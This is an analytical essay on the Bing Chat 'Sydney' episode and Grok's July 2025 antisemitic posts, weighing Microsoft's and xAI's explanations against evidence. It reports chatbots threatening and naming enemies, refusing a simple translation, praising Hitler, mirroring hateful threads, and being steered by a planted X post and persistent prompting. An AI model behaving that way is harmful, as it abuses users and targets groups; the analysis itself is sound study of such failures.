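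A simple model shows how this bears on length. Let *ε* be the chance per turn that a well-behaved conversation goes bad, and *r* the chance per turn that a bad one recovers. The share of conversations that are in a bad state after *t* turns is then:

b_t = ε / (ε + r) × (1 − (1 − ε − r)^t)

Suppose that *ε* is 2%. If the model never recovers (*r* = 0), the share climbs to 64% after 50 turns. If it has an even chance of recovering at each turn (*r* = 50%), the share is about 4% after 5, 15 or 50 turns. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why long conversations are dangerous mainly for a model that recovers badly. Gwern similarly wrote that Sydney's errors accumulated, whereas ChatGPT tended to recover from them, and that shortening the conversation was a crude way to limit the damage.

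So the hypothesis is compatible with Microsoft's explanation. It could explain why long conversations harmed this model so much and, if Microsoft had since trained the model to recover, why the company could later allow 30 turns.

#### The evidence for it

Part of Gwern's case rested on timing. Microsoft launched Bing Chat about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, in a race with Google, and setting up RLHF from scratch takes a long time. Supervised fine-tuning is much easier, so a team with a deadline would prefer it. Gwern doubted that OpenAI would have shared its feedback data with Microsoft. The timing argument is weakened by the account of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who described seeing the new model in the summer of 2022. Gwern allowed that this might extend the schedule to six months, but thought that was still not long.

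Sydney's repetitive writing also suggested that its training was unfinished. It often wrote several sentences in a row with the same structure and only a few words changed. Models that have only been through pretraining often do this, and RLHF tends to remove it because the people who rate replies strongly dislike it.

At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering for responsible AI, said the company was working with OpenAI to "improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". She also described the team's tests of Bing with a simulated hostile user, but did not mention reinforcement learning. Gwern thought this omission was significant because the talk was so detailed. It is only modest evidence, since a speaker at a product launch may leave out a lot and, as another participant in the thread pointed out, people in the field often use "fine-tuning" for any extra training,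 including RLHF.

Bird's talk is better evidence about testing. It shows that Microsoft had its simulated user in time for the launch, which was not entirely clear from the company's later document on responsible AI. Her main example was a user planning an attack on a school, so the team may have been looking for dangerous information rather than for a chatbot that took offence. That would match Parakhin's account of what his team had focused on.

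Gwern also cited Parakhin's remark of 1 March that Bing's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggested to Gwern that RLHF was new for Bing. The remark doesn't establish this, because Parakhin was explaining how the modes differed from one another and could just as naturally have given the same answer if every earlier version had also been through RLHF.

#### Objections in the thread

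Gwern thought the leaked instructions were largely the model's invention, and that the name Sydney and an outdated 2022 date had entered its weights through fine-tuning. Another participant answered that he had extracted the same text many times and that it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which would happen with a prompt but not with a memory from training. Microsoft also confirmed to journalists that the leaked rules were genuine. Gwern was probably wrong about the instructions, but the main hypothesis doesn't depend on this point.

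A more serious objection was that Microsoft might have used RLHF to reward a different character. If raters preferred a livelier assistant, the training would have produced one, and Bing's temper would be the result of an unfortunate choice of personality rather than a missing stage of training. In 2023 this was only a suggestion. Parakhin's later recollection that his team had deliberately made the chatbot "a little bit on edge" gives it some support, but the suggestion does not explain the repetition.

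One participant was puzzled that Sydney argued with everybody, since researchers at Anthropic had found that large models tend to tell users what they want to hear, with or without RLHF. The participant had tried to reproduce the finding on OpenAI's models and saw the tendency in some of those trained on human feedback, but in none that were only pretrained. If that pattern held for Bing, its quarrelsomeness would support Gwern's view. Gwern was more cautious and replied that Sydney was a reasonably polite assistant until somebody started an argument.

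The most direct contradiction came later in 2023, when Microsoft staff told a reporter that the company had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers around the world comparing pairs of answers. Gwern could not reconcile this with Sydney's behaviour and suspected that the events in the account were out of order and that the training it described was done after February. That is possible, because Bing did change a lot in the spring, but it is also a convenient way to dismiss the only explicit statement about RLHF from people who had worked on the system.

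#### What OpenAI's warning confirms

Gwern later added a note to the original comment, saying that it had "now been confirmed" that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. The note traces back to two pieces of news. In March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it. That settled the first part of the hypothesis, that Sydney was a GPT-4 model, which had been a guess in February.

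The other is a *Wall Street Journal* report on the strained partnership between the two companies. Roach summarises it in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, writing that OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting the early model into Bing, mentioning "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, and that Microsoft went ahead. The *Journal* attributed the warning to people familiar with the matter. According to them, OpenAI had said that the unreleased GPT-4 had not received more training and that reducing such responses would take time.

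Gwern took this as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But the *Journal*'s sources did not specify what "more training" meant. It could have meant RLHF, more RLHF than the model had already received, or another kind of fine-tuning. If the sources were right, the model's makers already considered it unfinished and expected it to give bizarre replies before it had a million users.

OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and then spent about six months refining the model's behaviour. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, recalled that the early model "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror" and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said it could suggest "crazy, manipulative things" to somebody who asked how to persuade a person to date them. Feedback from hundreds of human testers then reduced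 some of this behaviour.

Willner's mirror comparison closely matches Microsoft's second cause, the model's habit of answering in the user's tone. Microsoft said in its post that the habit took a lot of prompting to bring out, while Willner described it as a known feature of a model that had not yet been through its last stage of training. Bing Chat therefore probably launched with much less of that training than OpenAI's own products had, but it is still uncertain whether it had any.

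### When Bing read about itself

Bing Chat could also search the web during a conversation, which ChatGPT could not do then, and by mid-February the web contained a good deal about Bing Chat. Given only von Hagen's name, it found out that he had published its rules.

When a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Bing about an article saying that the chatbot made wild claims, such as that Microsoft spied on its employees, Bing replied that this was a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft", according to Eagle News' *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy*. The article was probably about an earlier conversation in which Bing told *The Verge* that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. If so, news coverage of Bing's earlier output had become part of the context for a new conversation.

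When Tom's Hardware asked Bing about its bad publicity and the people who had "hacked" it, the chatbot singled out two people who had harmed it. It also said it would like to sue several publications for libel, including *Ars Technica* and the *New York Times*. In another case described in *AI #1*, a user asked about an attack that tricks a chatbot into revealing its instructions. Bing called the author of the attack its enemy, then called the user an enemy for asking.

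Those users had raised the subject of Bing's conduct themselves. In a more striking example from the same round-up, the user had only asked for a translation from Russian. Bing found the text's original source, refused to translate it, and replied that it was not sick or violent and that the user was hurting its feelings. The text was presumably about Bing, and a chatbot without a search engine would have been less likely to make that connection.

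Retrieved articles could affect the model in two ways. An article that criticises Bing could provoke it, much as a user's insult would. An article that quotes Bing's threats could also serve as a script by showing the model how a character called Sydney talks. Gwern was more worried about the script, and expected Sydney to become stranger as its context filled with descriptions of its strangest replies. The reported cases look more like provocation, because Bing mostly denied the stories and attacked the people who wrote them rather than acting out what they described.

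The effect of a web search probably depended on what it found, which would explain why searches tended to bring the ordinary Bing back for Thompson. A page of dry facts makes a dry answer more likely, while an article about Bing's misbehavior makes an angry one more likely. The turn limit didn't prevent these angry answers, because a single question could lead Bing to such an article. Microsoft's ban on discussing Bing itself was a better remedy.

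Retrieval can't be the whole cause either. When Gupta complained in November 2022, there was no scandal for the chatbot to find online. The argument over what year it was concerned a film, and if a web page contributed, it was probably an old one that said the film wasn't out yet. Bing's declaration of love for Roose also didn't come from news coverage.

### Why Bing wrote threats and love letters

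Microsoft's explanation accounts well for Bing's muddled replies, such as those that continued an earlier topic. It also explains why most people, who asked two or three questions and left, saw nothing odd.

The replies that made Bing famous were coherent and kept to one character for several turns. A model can sustain a character like that only if its weights already make the character a fairly likely way to continue. A long conversation can give the character more chance to appear, but it can't create it. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on dialogues from its older chatbots, which were full of small talk and emoji, and that these produced the emotional and manipulative manner. Nobody outside the company has been able to check this. Even without those dialogues, the pretraining data would have contained many jealous lovers and vengeful computers for the model to imitate.

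The context then helped determine which character Bing played. Roose's preceding messages help explain why Bing declared its love for him. After Bing had asked him to stop, he went back to easier questions and rebuilt its apparent trust. He assured it that he was its friend and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. In fiction, a declaration of love is one of the most common answers to that request. The length of the conversation was essential in the sense that two hours gave Roose time to set up this scene.

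Bing's refusal to drop the subject is harder to explain. Roose turned it down and tried to talk about other things, and a model with more practice at recovering would probably have taken one of those opportunities. Unfinished training explains more here than the length of the conversation does. ChatGPT also allowed long conversations, and people had spent months provoking it, but it seldom behaved like this, so length alone can't account for the difference. The comparison is rough, since ChatGPT had different instructions and no search engine.

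## xAI's explanation that a code change restored old prompt instructions

xAI explained Grok's breakdown in far more detail than Microsoft had explained Bing Chat's. Overnight between 11 and 12 July 2025, the @grok account posted a long statement that apologised for "horrific behavior", gave the hour at which the trouble began and quoted the instructions that xAI held responsible. Grok writes nearly all of that account's posts, but TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) judged that this one appeared to come from the company. Grok's later replies about a "bug-induced nightmare", which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, look like ordinary chatbot output.

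xAI's long statement was the third explanation in four days. On 8 July the account had posted that X's users helped xAI to "update the model where training could be improved", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No*. On 9 July, Engadget reports, Musk wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both remarks were about the model, but in the long statement xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called "independent of the underlying language model". This last account deserves the most weight because companies often learn more as they investigate, and it is the only one with much technical content.

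### How a post on X becomes a prompt

When someone types @grok under a post, software has to turn what is on the screen into a text that the language model can continue. xAI has not published that software, but the steps are roughly these:

post that mentions @grok → software collects the thread → software adds the instructions → language model writes a reply → software posts the reply on X

Anything earlier in this chain is "upstream" of what comes later. A "code path" is the series of steps a program takes for a particular request. Most programs contain many paths, including some that developers have declared obsolete, or "deprecated", but not yet deleted.

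In a hypothetical case, the software has a rule that adds some old instructions to any request in an old format. No request has used that format for months, so the rule does nothing. An engineer then changes the program that passes posts along and accidentally makes requests use the old format again. The old instructions come back, although nobody has edited them or the main prompt. xAI did not say whether anything like this happened. It wrote only that the update "triggered an unintended action" that appended the instructions.

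Before the update, Grok generated replies from the ordinary system prompt and the thread. The update added the deprecated instructions to that input but left the model's weights unchanged. The cause was independent of the model in that sense, but a model with other weights might not have praised Hitler when given the same text.

In July, members of the House of Representatives asked xAI why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's "training data and model weights", according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). Jewish Insider later reported that xAI replied in August that the cause was an "unintended update", and that its head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". In these statements, xAI again identified the trigger but didn't address the lawmakers' question about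 the model.

### The sixteen hours

xAI dated the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and wrote that it disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes, which matches the 16 hours xAI gave for how long the update was active. In Eastern time, the period ran from 2 a.m. to 6:13 p.m. on 8 July. It covers the reply about Cindy Steinberg and the praise of Hitler that followed, and it ends just after the last text post that Czopek described.

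xAI also wrote that none of its other services had the problem. Mowshowitz had already noted, before the statement came out, that by all reports the private Grok tab was behaving normally while the public account was not. This is good evidence for xAI's account. If the same model ran both services, the weights alone cannot explain why only one of them failed. The comparison isn't perfect, because people in a private chat were not calling on Grok in the middle of a neo-Nazi thread.

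Grok gave one antisemitic reply at least 30 hours before the update, so the update can't have caused it. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that, sometime between Musk's announcement on Friday 4 July and the evening of Sunday 6 July, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into films. Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics held them responsible for "progressive ideologies". This reply was milder than what followed, and Grok was answering a leading question and partly attributing the claim to critics. Still, the update can explain why Grok got so much worse on 8 July, but not how the antisemitism began.

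The timetable also shows that xAI was slow to act. Its staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July but left the bot running for at least three more hours. xAI said it finally switched the bot off because of "increased abusive usage", a phrase that puts some of the blame on users.

### The instructions that came back

The Dutch web page *groks instructies*, which reposts the statement, lists all eleven restored instructions. Most are mundane. Grok was told to answer in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and avoid promising users anything. One line described it as "maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions).

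xAI named three of the eleven as "operative". One told Grok to tell it like it is and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to sometimes set aside its "core values" to be engaging, which could mean giving unethical or controversial opinions. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. xAI singled out the line about tone, which it said made Grok prioritize following the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

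This explanation closely fits Grok's reply under Andrew Torba's post. People in the thread were already gleeful about Grok's antisemitism, and the user who questioned Grok assumed there was a problem for some historical figure to deal with. The instruction about tone favoured an answer that shared this assumption. An objection would have been less engaging, and the instruction about offending people removed one of the usual reasons to hold back.

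The Steinberg reply is harder to explain this way. The user asked a neutral four-word question. The troll account had mocked dead white children, so a reply that copied its tone would presumably have mocked them too. Grok instead attacked the woman and sneered at her surname. Engadget also describes Nazi references in replies to users who had not asked for them. Mowshowitz points out that a message to Grok can contain invisible text, so even a complete set of screenshots might not settle what Grok was copying.

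With the line about tone, xAI had at some point instructed Grok to mirror tone, which Microsoft had described Bing Chat as doing unintentionally.

Strangers' posts could also influence Grok before July. Willison describes a February 2025 experiment in which Fabian Stelzer posted disguised instructions on X along with a nonsense keyword. When a prompt contained the keyword, Grok found the post and replied with a haiku praising an AI product. So when xAI wrote that the deprecated code made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", it was probably describing an increase in a weakness Grok already had.

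Another restored line should have helped by telling Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", but Grok evidently didn't follow it. In May, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* that models can respond unpredictably to a system prompt, especially when it conflicts with other instructions. On 8 July, Grok had to reconcile eleven extra lines with one another and with its usual prompt.

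### How xAI says it found the three lines

xAI wrote that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. To do this for a prompt, engineers can take the threads that produced bad replies and run them again many times, first with all the instructions and then with one line missing. If the bad replies become much rarer without a certain line, that line was contributing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

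| Restored lines in the prompt | Abusive replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| All eleven | 80 |
| All except "not afraid to offend" | 15 |
| All except the line about tone | 10 |
| All except "just like a human" | 40 |
| All except "reply in the same language" | 79 |

In this example, the line about language is harmless, but the other three matter. Removing them one at a time lowers the count by 65, 70 and 40. These drops add up to 175, although the whole set of instructions raised the count by only 78, because each line loses much of its effect without the others.

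Testing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines were each enough to cause the trouble, removing either one would change little, so neither would appear to be responsible. Engineers therefore also need to test combinations. Three lines can be included or left out in eight ways, but eleven lines have 2,048 possible combinations, so in practice engineers would test a selection.

The number of trials matters because bad replies may be rare. If one reply in 1,000 is abusive, a test of 100 replies has about a 90% chance of finding none. It takes about 3,000 clean replies to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A count of bad replies from the live service can't replace such a test. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, but nobody outside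 xAI knows how many replies it wrote in that hour.

xAI listed the restored instructions, named the three it blamed and described their effects. It did not publish other details that a full report would include, such as the rate of abusive replies with and without each instruction, the number of trials behind each rate and the rule for deciding what counted as abusive. It also left out the threads, the complete prompt and the exact version of the model.

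The missing model version makes the work hard to repeat. Willison took the failing model to be Grok 3, and xAI released Grok 4 the day after the shutdown. Wyatt Walls, an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI had also been fine-tuning the model around then. If so, testing an earlier or later copy could give a different result. The wording of the instructions is also slightly uncertain, because xAI at one point quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in those words on its list.

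This kind of ablation also keeps the model fixed, so even with more data it can't show whether Grok was unusually susceptible to such instructions. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that a small change to a system prompt could push other models into Nazism.

xAI's central claim is still fairly credible. The company committed itself to exact wording and times, and the healthy private chatbot supports the idea that something specific to @grok had changed. Its choice of the three lines is plausible too, but readers have to take it on trust.

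### Testing before and after

xAI said it tests a new language model first by itself and then inside @grok, where people try to make it misbehave. These tests include trying the special system prompt against "the distribution of personas on X". xAI did not say whether the 7 July update went through them. If testers supplied the approved prompt themselves, they would have missed any lines that upstream code added in the live service. A test that ran a real hostile thread from X through the whole service should have had a good chance of finding the problem.

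In their letter of 21 July, Senator Jacky Rosen and colleagues asked xAI to explain by 11 August whether it had followed a different process this time, whether there had been warning signs and, if so, why it released the update. Rosen later complained that xAI had answered none of the questions, according to her office.

For the repair, xAI deleted the restored instructions, removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system", which means that it reorganised the software without intending to change what it does. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and further checks before release. Simulating the original threads was the right test, though xAI did not publish the results. Since so much changed at once, Grok's better behaviour afterwards does not confirm that the three lines were the cause. (Grok 4 soon needed a separate fix, because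 its web searches were turning up the MechaHitler story.)

### The prompts on GitHub

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May on GitHub, a site where developers share code. xAI describes the collection as prompts for its chat assistant and "the `@grok` bot on X", so a reader could reasonably expect to find there what the bot was told.

The Verge reported that xAI added several lines to Grok's public prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. Besides the line about politically incorrect claims, xAI added an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The Verge noted at the time that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

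Many people concluded that the line about political incorrectness, which xAI deleted on 8 July, was to blame. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* suggested that it and the line about the media had probably contributed, and on 10 July Willison called the same two lines his best guess at the cause. Two days later he added a correction because xAI had blamed different instructions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI had blamed, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

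The two lines sound alike, but the public one allowed Grok to make unpopular claims if it had evidence for them. The restored one was about offending people and didn't require evidence, so it is easier to see how it could encourage a sneer about a surname.

The gap in the prompt history doesn't show that xAI's account is false. xAI began publishing prompts only in May 2025, so an instruction it had retired before then would not have appeared. Some of the restored text seems to be old. It included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a very similar warning in the prompt from two months earlier.

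xAI's account is very hard to check. Someone who read every published version of the prompt on 8 July would not have known that the restored lines existed, and would probably have blamed the wrong line, as Willison did. Outsiders know the eleven lines only because xAI listed them, and still cannot tell where they appeared in the prompt or exactly what surrounded them. Willison pointed out that xAI updated the public collection by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. That would help, but it would not be enough if the software could still add text after reading the prompt from the file. A record of the complete text that the model received for each reply would be better.

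The public changes may also have contributed, though xAI did not discuss this. The line from 6 July was probably still in use for most of the 16 hours, so the model would have received it together with the restored lines. xAI did not report whether its experiments also removed that line. Walls noticed that a much larger edit two days earlier had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Removing those lines would also have made Grok more susceptible to what people posted, the effect xAI attributed to the deprecated code.

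Outsiders can test the prompts that xAI published. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's API, which lets other programs use the model, with system prompts from different dates. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the published prompts, and it shows that a few lines can shift the political slant of Grok's answers. But it doesn't recreate the conditions of 8 July, when @grok also had the restored lines and an angry thread in its context.

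On 15 July, according to The Decoder, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers. The company apparently did not think this permission had caused the breakdown, which is consistent with what it said about its experiments.

### Two earlier explanations

xAI had blamed changes to Grok's prompt twice before in 2025. In February users discovered an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed it to an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". This person had come from OpenAI and, Babuschkin wrote, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change once users had pointed it out, and Babuschkin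 was glad that the company kept its prompts open.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this person had bypassed its code review, but did not name anyone. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

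In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, welcomed xAI's publication of its prompts but was not sure it would last. She warned that it could turn into "transparency theater" if it embarrassed Musk, and she also asked for audit trails of Grok's outputs. xAI was still publishing prompts in July, but they did not include the lines it later blamed.

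xAI attributed the July incident to an accidental effect of an ordinary software update, not to a rogue employee or a breach of the rules. This may be why the safeguards from May did not prevent it, since a rule against editing the prompt without review does not necessarily cover a program that adds text to the prompt. xAI must have written the old instructions and later stopped using them, but its explanation leaves out why. If the company retired them because they caused trouble, it already had reason to know they were dangerous.

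The instructions also account for much less of Grok's behavior in July than in the earlier cases. Grok ignored certain sources in February because it had been ordered to, and in May an order about a political topic led it to raise that topic everywhere. (xAI's May explanation fits less well with another reply from that month, in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. Rosen and colleagues write that the company blamed an unauthorized modification for that too.) The eleven lines restored in July told Grok to be blunt, engaging and in tune with the conversation. None of them mentioned Jews, Hitler or surnames, or told it to take a political position, so the antisemitism had to come from the posts it was reading or from what the model had learned in training. Musk complained on 12 July of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to News From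 The States' *Bacon joins probe of Musk and Grok AI*.

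## Evidence about the Grok model apart from the changed prompt

Musk made this complaint about garbage on the same day xAI published its apology. In posts that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and its "woke" opposite, and that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt. He expected xAI's next foundation model, V7, to be much better. (A foundation model is the general-purpose model that a company pretrains and then fine-tunes into products.)

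Within a day, xAI had said the cause was independent of the language model, and Musk, the company's owner, had blamed the model. Whether the two statements conflict depends on what Musk was talking about.

### What Musk's remarks were about

On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He was discussing the previous day's posts, so he presumably meant the model that wrote them. The Star's *Elon Musk says his new AI model 'better than PhD level in everything'* (2025) and the newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* both identify that model as Grok 3.

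PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes another post, in which Musk blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. Musk's post came out before the apology and fits it well, which is some reason to think xAI had found a real fault in the prompt and did not settle on the story later.

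The remark about garbage is different because Musk was describing a difficulty he still had on 12 July, after xAI had removed the restored instructions and released Grok 4. He probably meant the current model or the pretrained base underneath it. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes a June post in which he had already complained of "far too much garbage" in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data. He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining on the result. He was objecting then to answers he thought too left-wing. On 13 July he returned to that theme, writing that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller right-wing one, and little in between.

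So the remark isn't a finding from an investigation of 8 July. Musk already believed that web data spoils models, and he applied the belief to MechaHitler as well. Still, he owned the company and had just spent hours working on the prompt, so his failure is informative. If Grok's prompt had been the only problem, deleting the bad lines would have solved it. (He was trying to do something harder than that, though, since he also wanted to keep Grok from sounding "woke".)

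xAI's apology and Musk's complaint are compatible if "independent of the underlying language model" means only that nobody changed the weights on the night of 7 July. Then the code update explains why Grok got worse that night, and the training data helps explain how bad it got. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that the model was not at fault. Musk's posts contradict that reading.

### Whether the failing model was Grok 3

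There is some doubt about which model wrote the posts. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* (2025), Max Read reports that Wyatt Walls, who had also pointed to the large prompt edit of 6 July, suspected xAI had put Grok 4 into the @grok account before announcing it. The evidence is that @grok had answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's opinions often.

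If Walls was right, @grok received new weights shortly before it broke down, and the change in the model would be an obvious possible cause. The private chatbot's normal behavior would also be weaker evidence for xAI's account, because it supports that account only if the chatbot ran the same model as @grok, and the chatbot may still have been running Grok 3.

The evidence is weak, however. Grok might have written as Musk because it had found one of his posts on the subject and copied it. The press reports naming Grok 3 are not strong evidence either, since Grok 3 was the only model the public knew about on 8 July. xAI could resolve the question by naming the version.

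The evidence that Grok had changed before the code update is clearer. According to Mowshowitz, a user asked @grok over the holiday weekend whether electing more Democrats would be bad. Grok said yes, citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but said no when asked the same about Republicans. Another user noticed that the published prompts had not changed and guessed that the sources Grok retrieved were the cause. Mowshowitz thought Grok might just have picked up one partisan source, as it might have picked up a left-wing one.

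On 4 July, two days before xAI edited the published prompt, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. The improvement could have been an unpublished instruction, a new way of choosing sources or a round of fine-tuning. Only fine-tuning would have changed the model's weights. xAI's explanation of 8 July covers none of these possibilities.

### The same questions under different prompts

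The *New York Times* test provides better evidence about the model. Using system prompts from different dates, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They referred to different versions of Grok, but only the instructions differed. In the earlier notation, they changed *c* and kept *w* fixed, so any difference between the versions came from the prompt or from chance.

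The Decoder gives the example of a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer it under the prompt of 16 May, but under the prompt of 6 July it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In another example, Grok said on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it was calling the idea "subjective fluff". The shift to the right was strongest on questions about government and the economy.

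Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination under every prompt, which suggests that the leaning came from the weights. Musk's complaint that a prompt could have only a limited effect was therefore partly right, although on these questions the prompts failed to shift the model to the right.

The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that xAI had not trained a generally far-right model, since such a model would presumably have given far-right answers even without instructions.

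A model can answer a survey sensibly and still behave terribly in a hostile thread. None of the 41 questions had Grok reply to a troll or an admiring neo-Nazi, as it did on 8 July. The method also assumes that old prompts are enough to recreate old behaviour. If xAI had fine-tuned the model between May and July, a test through the API would have run every prompt on the later weights and so could not have shown the effect of the fine-tuning.

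### CNN's attempt to draw out antisemitism

According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*, CNN's Hadas Gold paid for the upgraded versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and tried to get them to make antisemitic remarks by asking outright. After some persuading, Grok adopted a "white nationalist tone" and advised people to be careful around Jews.

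By then Grok 4 was xAI's newest model and the company had removed the eleven restored instructions. Grok evidently did not need them to produce antisemitic text. Gold's request led Grok to produce it this time, as the instructions and the thread had on 8 July.

The result is not very surprising, since a model that has read a great deal of white nationalist writing can imitate it. Fine-tuning is supposed to make it decline. Grok's initial resistance shows that it had some such training, but its eventual compliance shows that persistence could overcome it. This also fits Musk's description of a chatbot too eager to please. One reporter's conversations show that this can happen, but not how often. Requesting a white nationalist voice is also different from asking who the lady in a picture is.

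### A million posts on X

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence about @grok's ordinary behaviour. It contains 182,707 conversations involving the account, with 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. The researchers searched for Grok's replies, then worked up each thread to recover the earlier posts.

The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of toxicity. It flagged 366, which they give as 0.09% of Grok's replies. People wrote most of the million posts, and the percentage implies that Grok wrote roughly 400,000. Detoxify classed 150 of the flagged replies as obscene, 117 as toxic in general, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It classed none as threats or as identity attacks, its category for abuse based on race, religion or similar traits.

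Three people then read all 366 to see what had led to them. Grok was seldom toxic without encouragement. Sometimes a user had asked it to play a character. One asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. In other cases, Grok had copied a user's manner. After a user swore at it and used a slur, it correctly explained, in equally foul language, why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

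Migliarini and colleagues describe Grok's safety training as "shallow" because users could get round it simply by asking for a style. This supports both of xAI's main claims about behaviour, that Grok was too compliant and that it mirrored tone. It also suggests that mirroring was not limited to the 16 hours of the code update. But the data can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions. xAI had at some point told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and if the company removed that instruction only after March, some of the mirroring in the data was Grok following it.

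One exchange in the collection can be compared with the thread under Torba's post. A user who had just called Grok an "unsouled machine" asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Like the question about a historical figure, this one assumed that Jews were a problem and asked only for a solution. Grok replied that the phrase didn't fit the show and that the heroine was "not dealing with conspiracy stuff". So a hostile user and a loaded question were not always enough to draw an antisemitic reply.

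#### Why the study missed 8 July

Grok did make identity attacks in those seven months, although the study found none. On 8 July, it recommended Hitler and sneered at Jewish surnames in posts that thousands of people saw. Three features of the study help to explain how it could have missed them.

xAI deleted many of the posts. The researchers acknowledge that the worst failures may have disappeared before they could collect them, so the real rate was probably higher than 0.09%.

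They also sampled July more lightly. In most months they collected up to 300 conversations per six-hour block, but in July and the first week of August they collected about 150 while adjusting their software. The 16 hours of the code update fall within three or four blocks, so the collection has at most 450 to 600 conversations from those blocks, about a third of one percent of the total, and fewer if anyone had deleted some.

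The scoring program considered specific categories only if a reply's general toxicity score was above 0.9. It then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first that fit. Identity attacks came last, so a reply that was both obscene and bigoted would have been labeled obscene. Bigotry in polite language might not have scored above 0.9. For example, "Every damn time" contains no slur, and a reader has to know the meme to see what is wrong with it.

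The study is therefore good evidence that @grok was usually civil and that its ordinary lapses came from going along with users. It provides almost no evidence about 8 July, because a model's behavior can depend very heavily on what is in its context, and a low average is compatible with terrible behavior on a single day.

### Grok 4 read about MechaHitler

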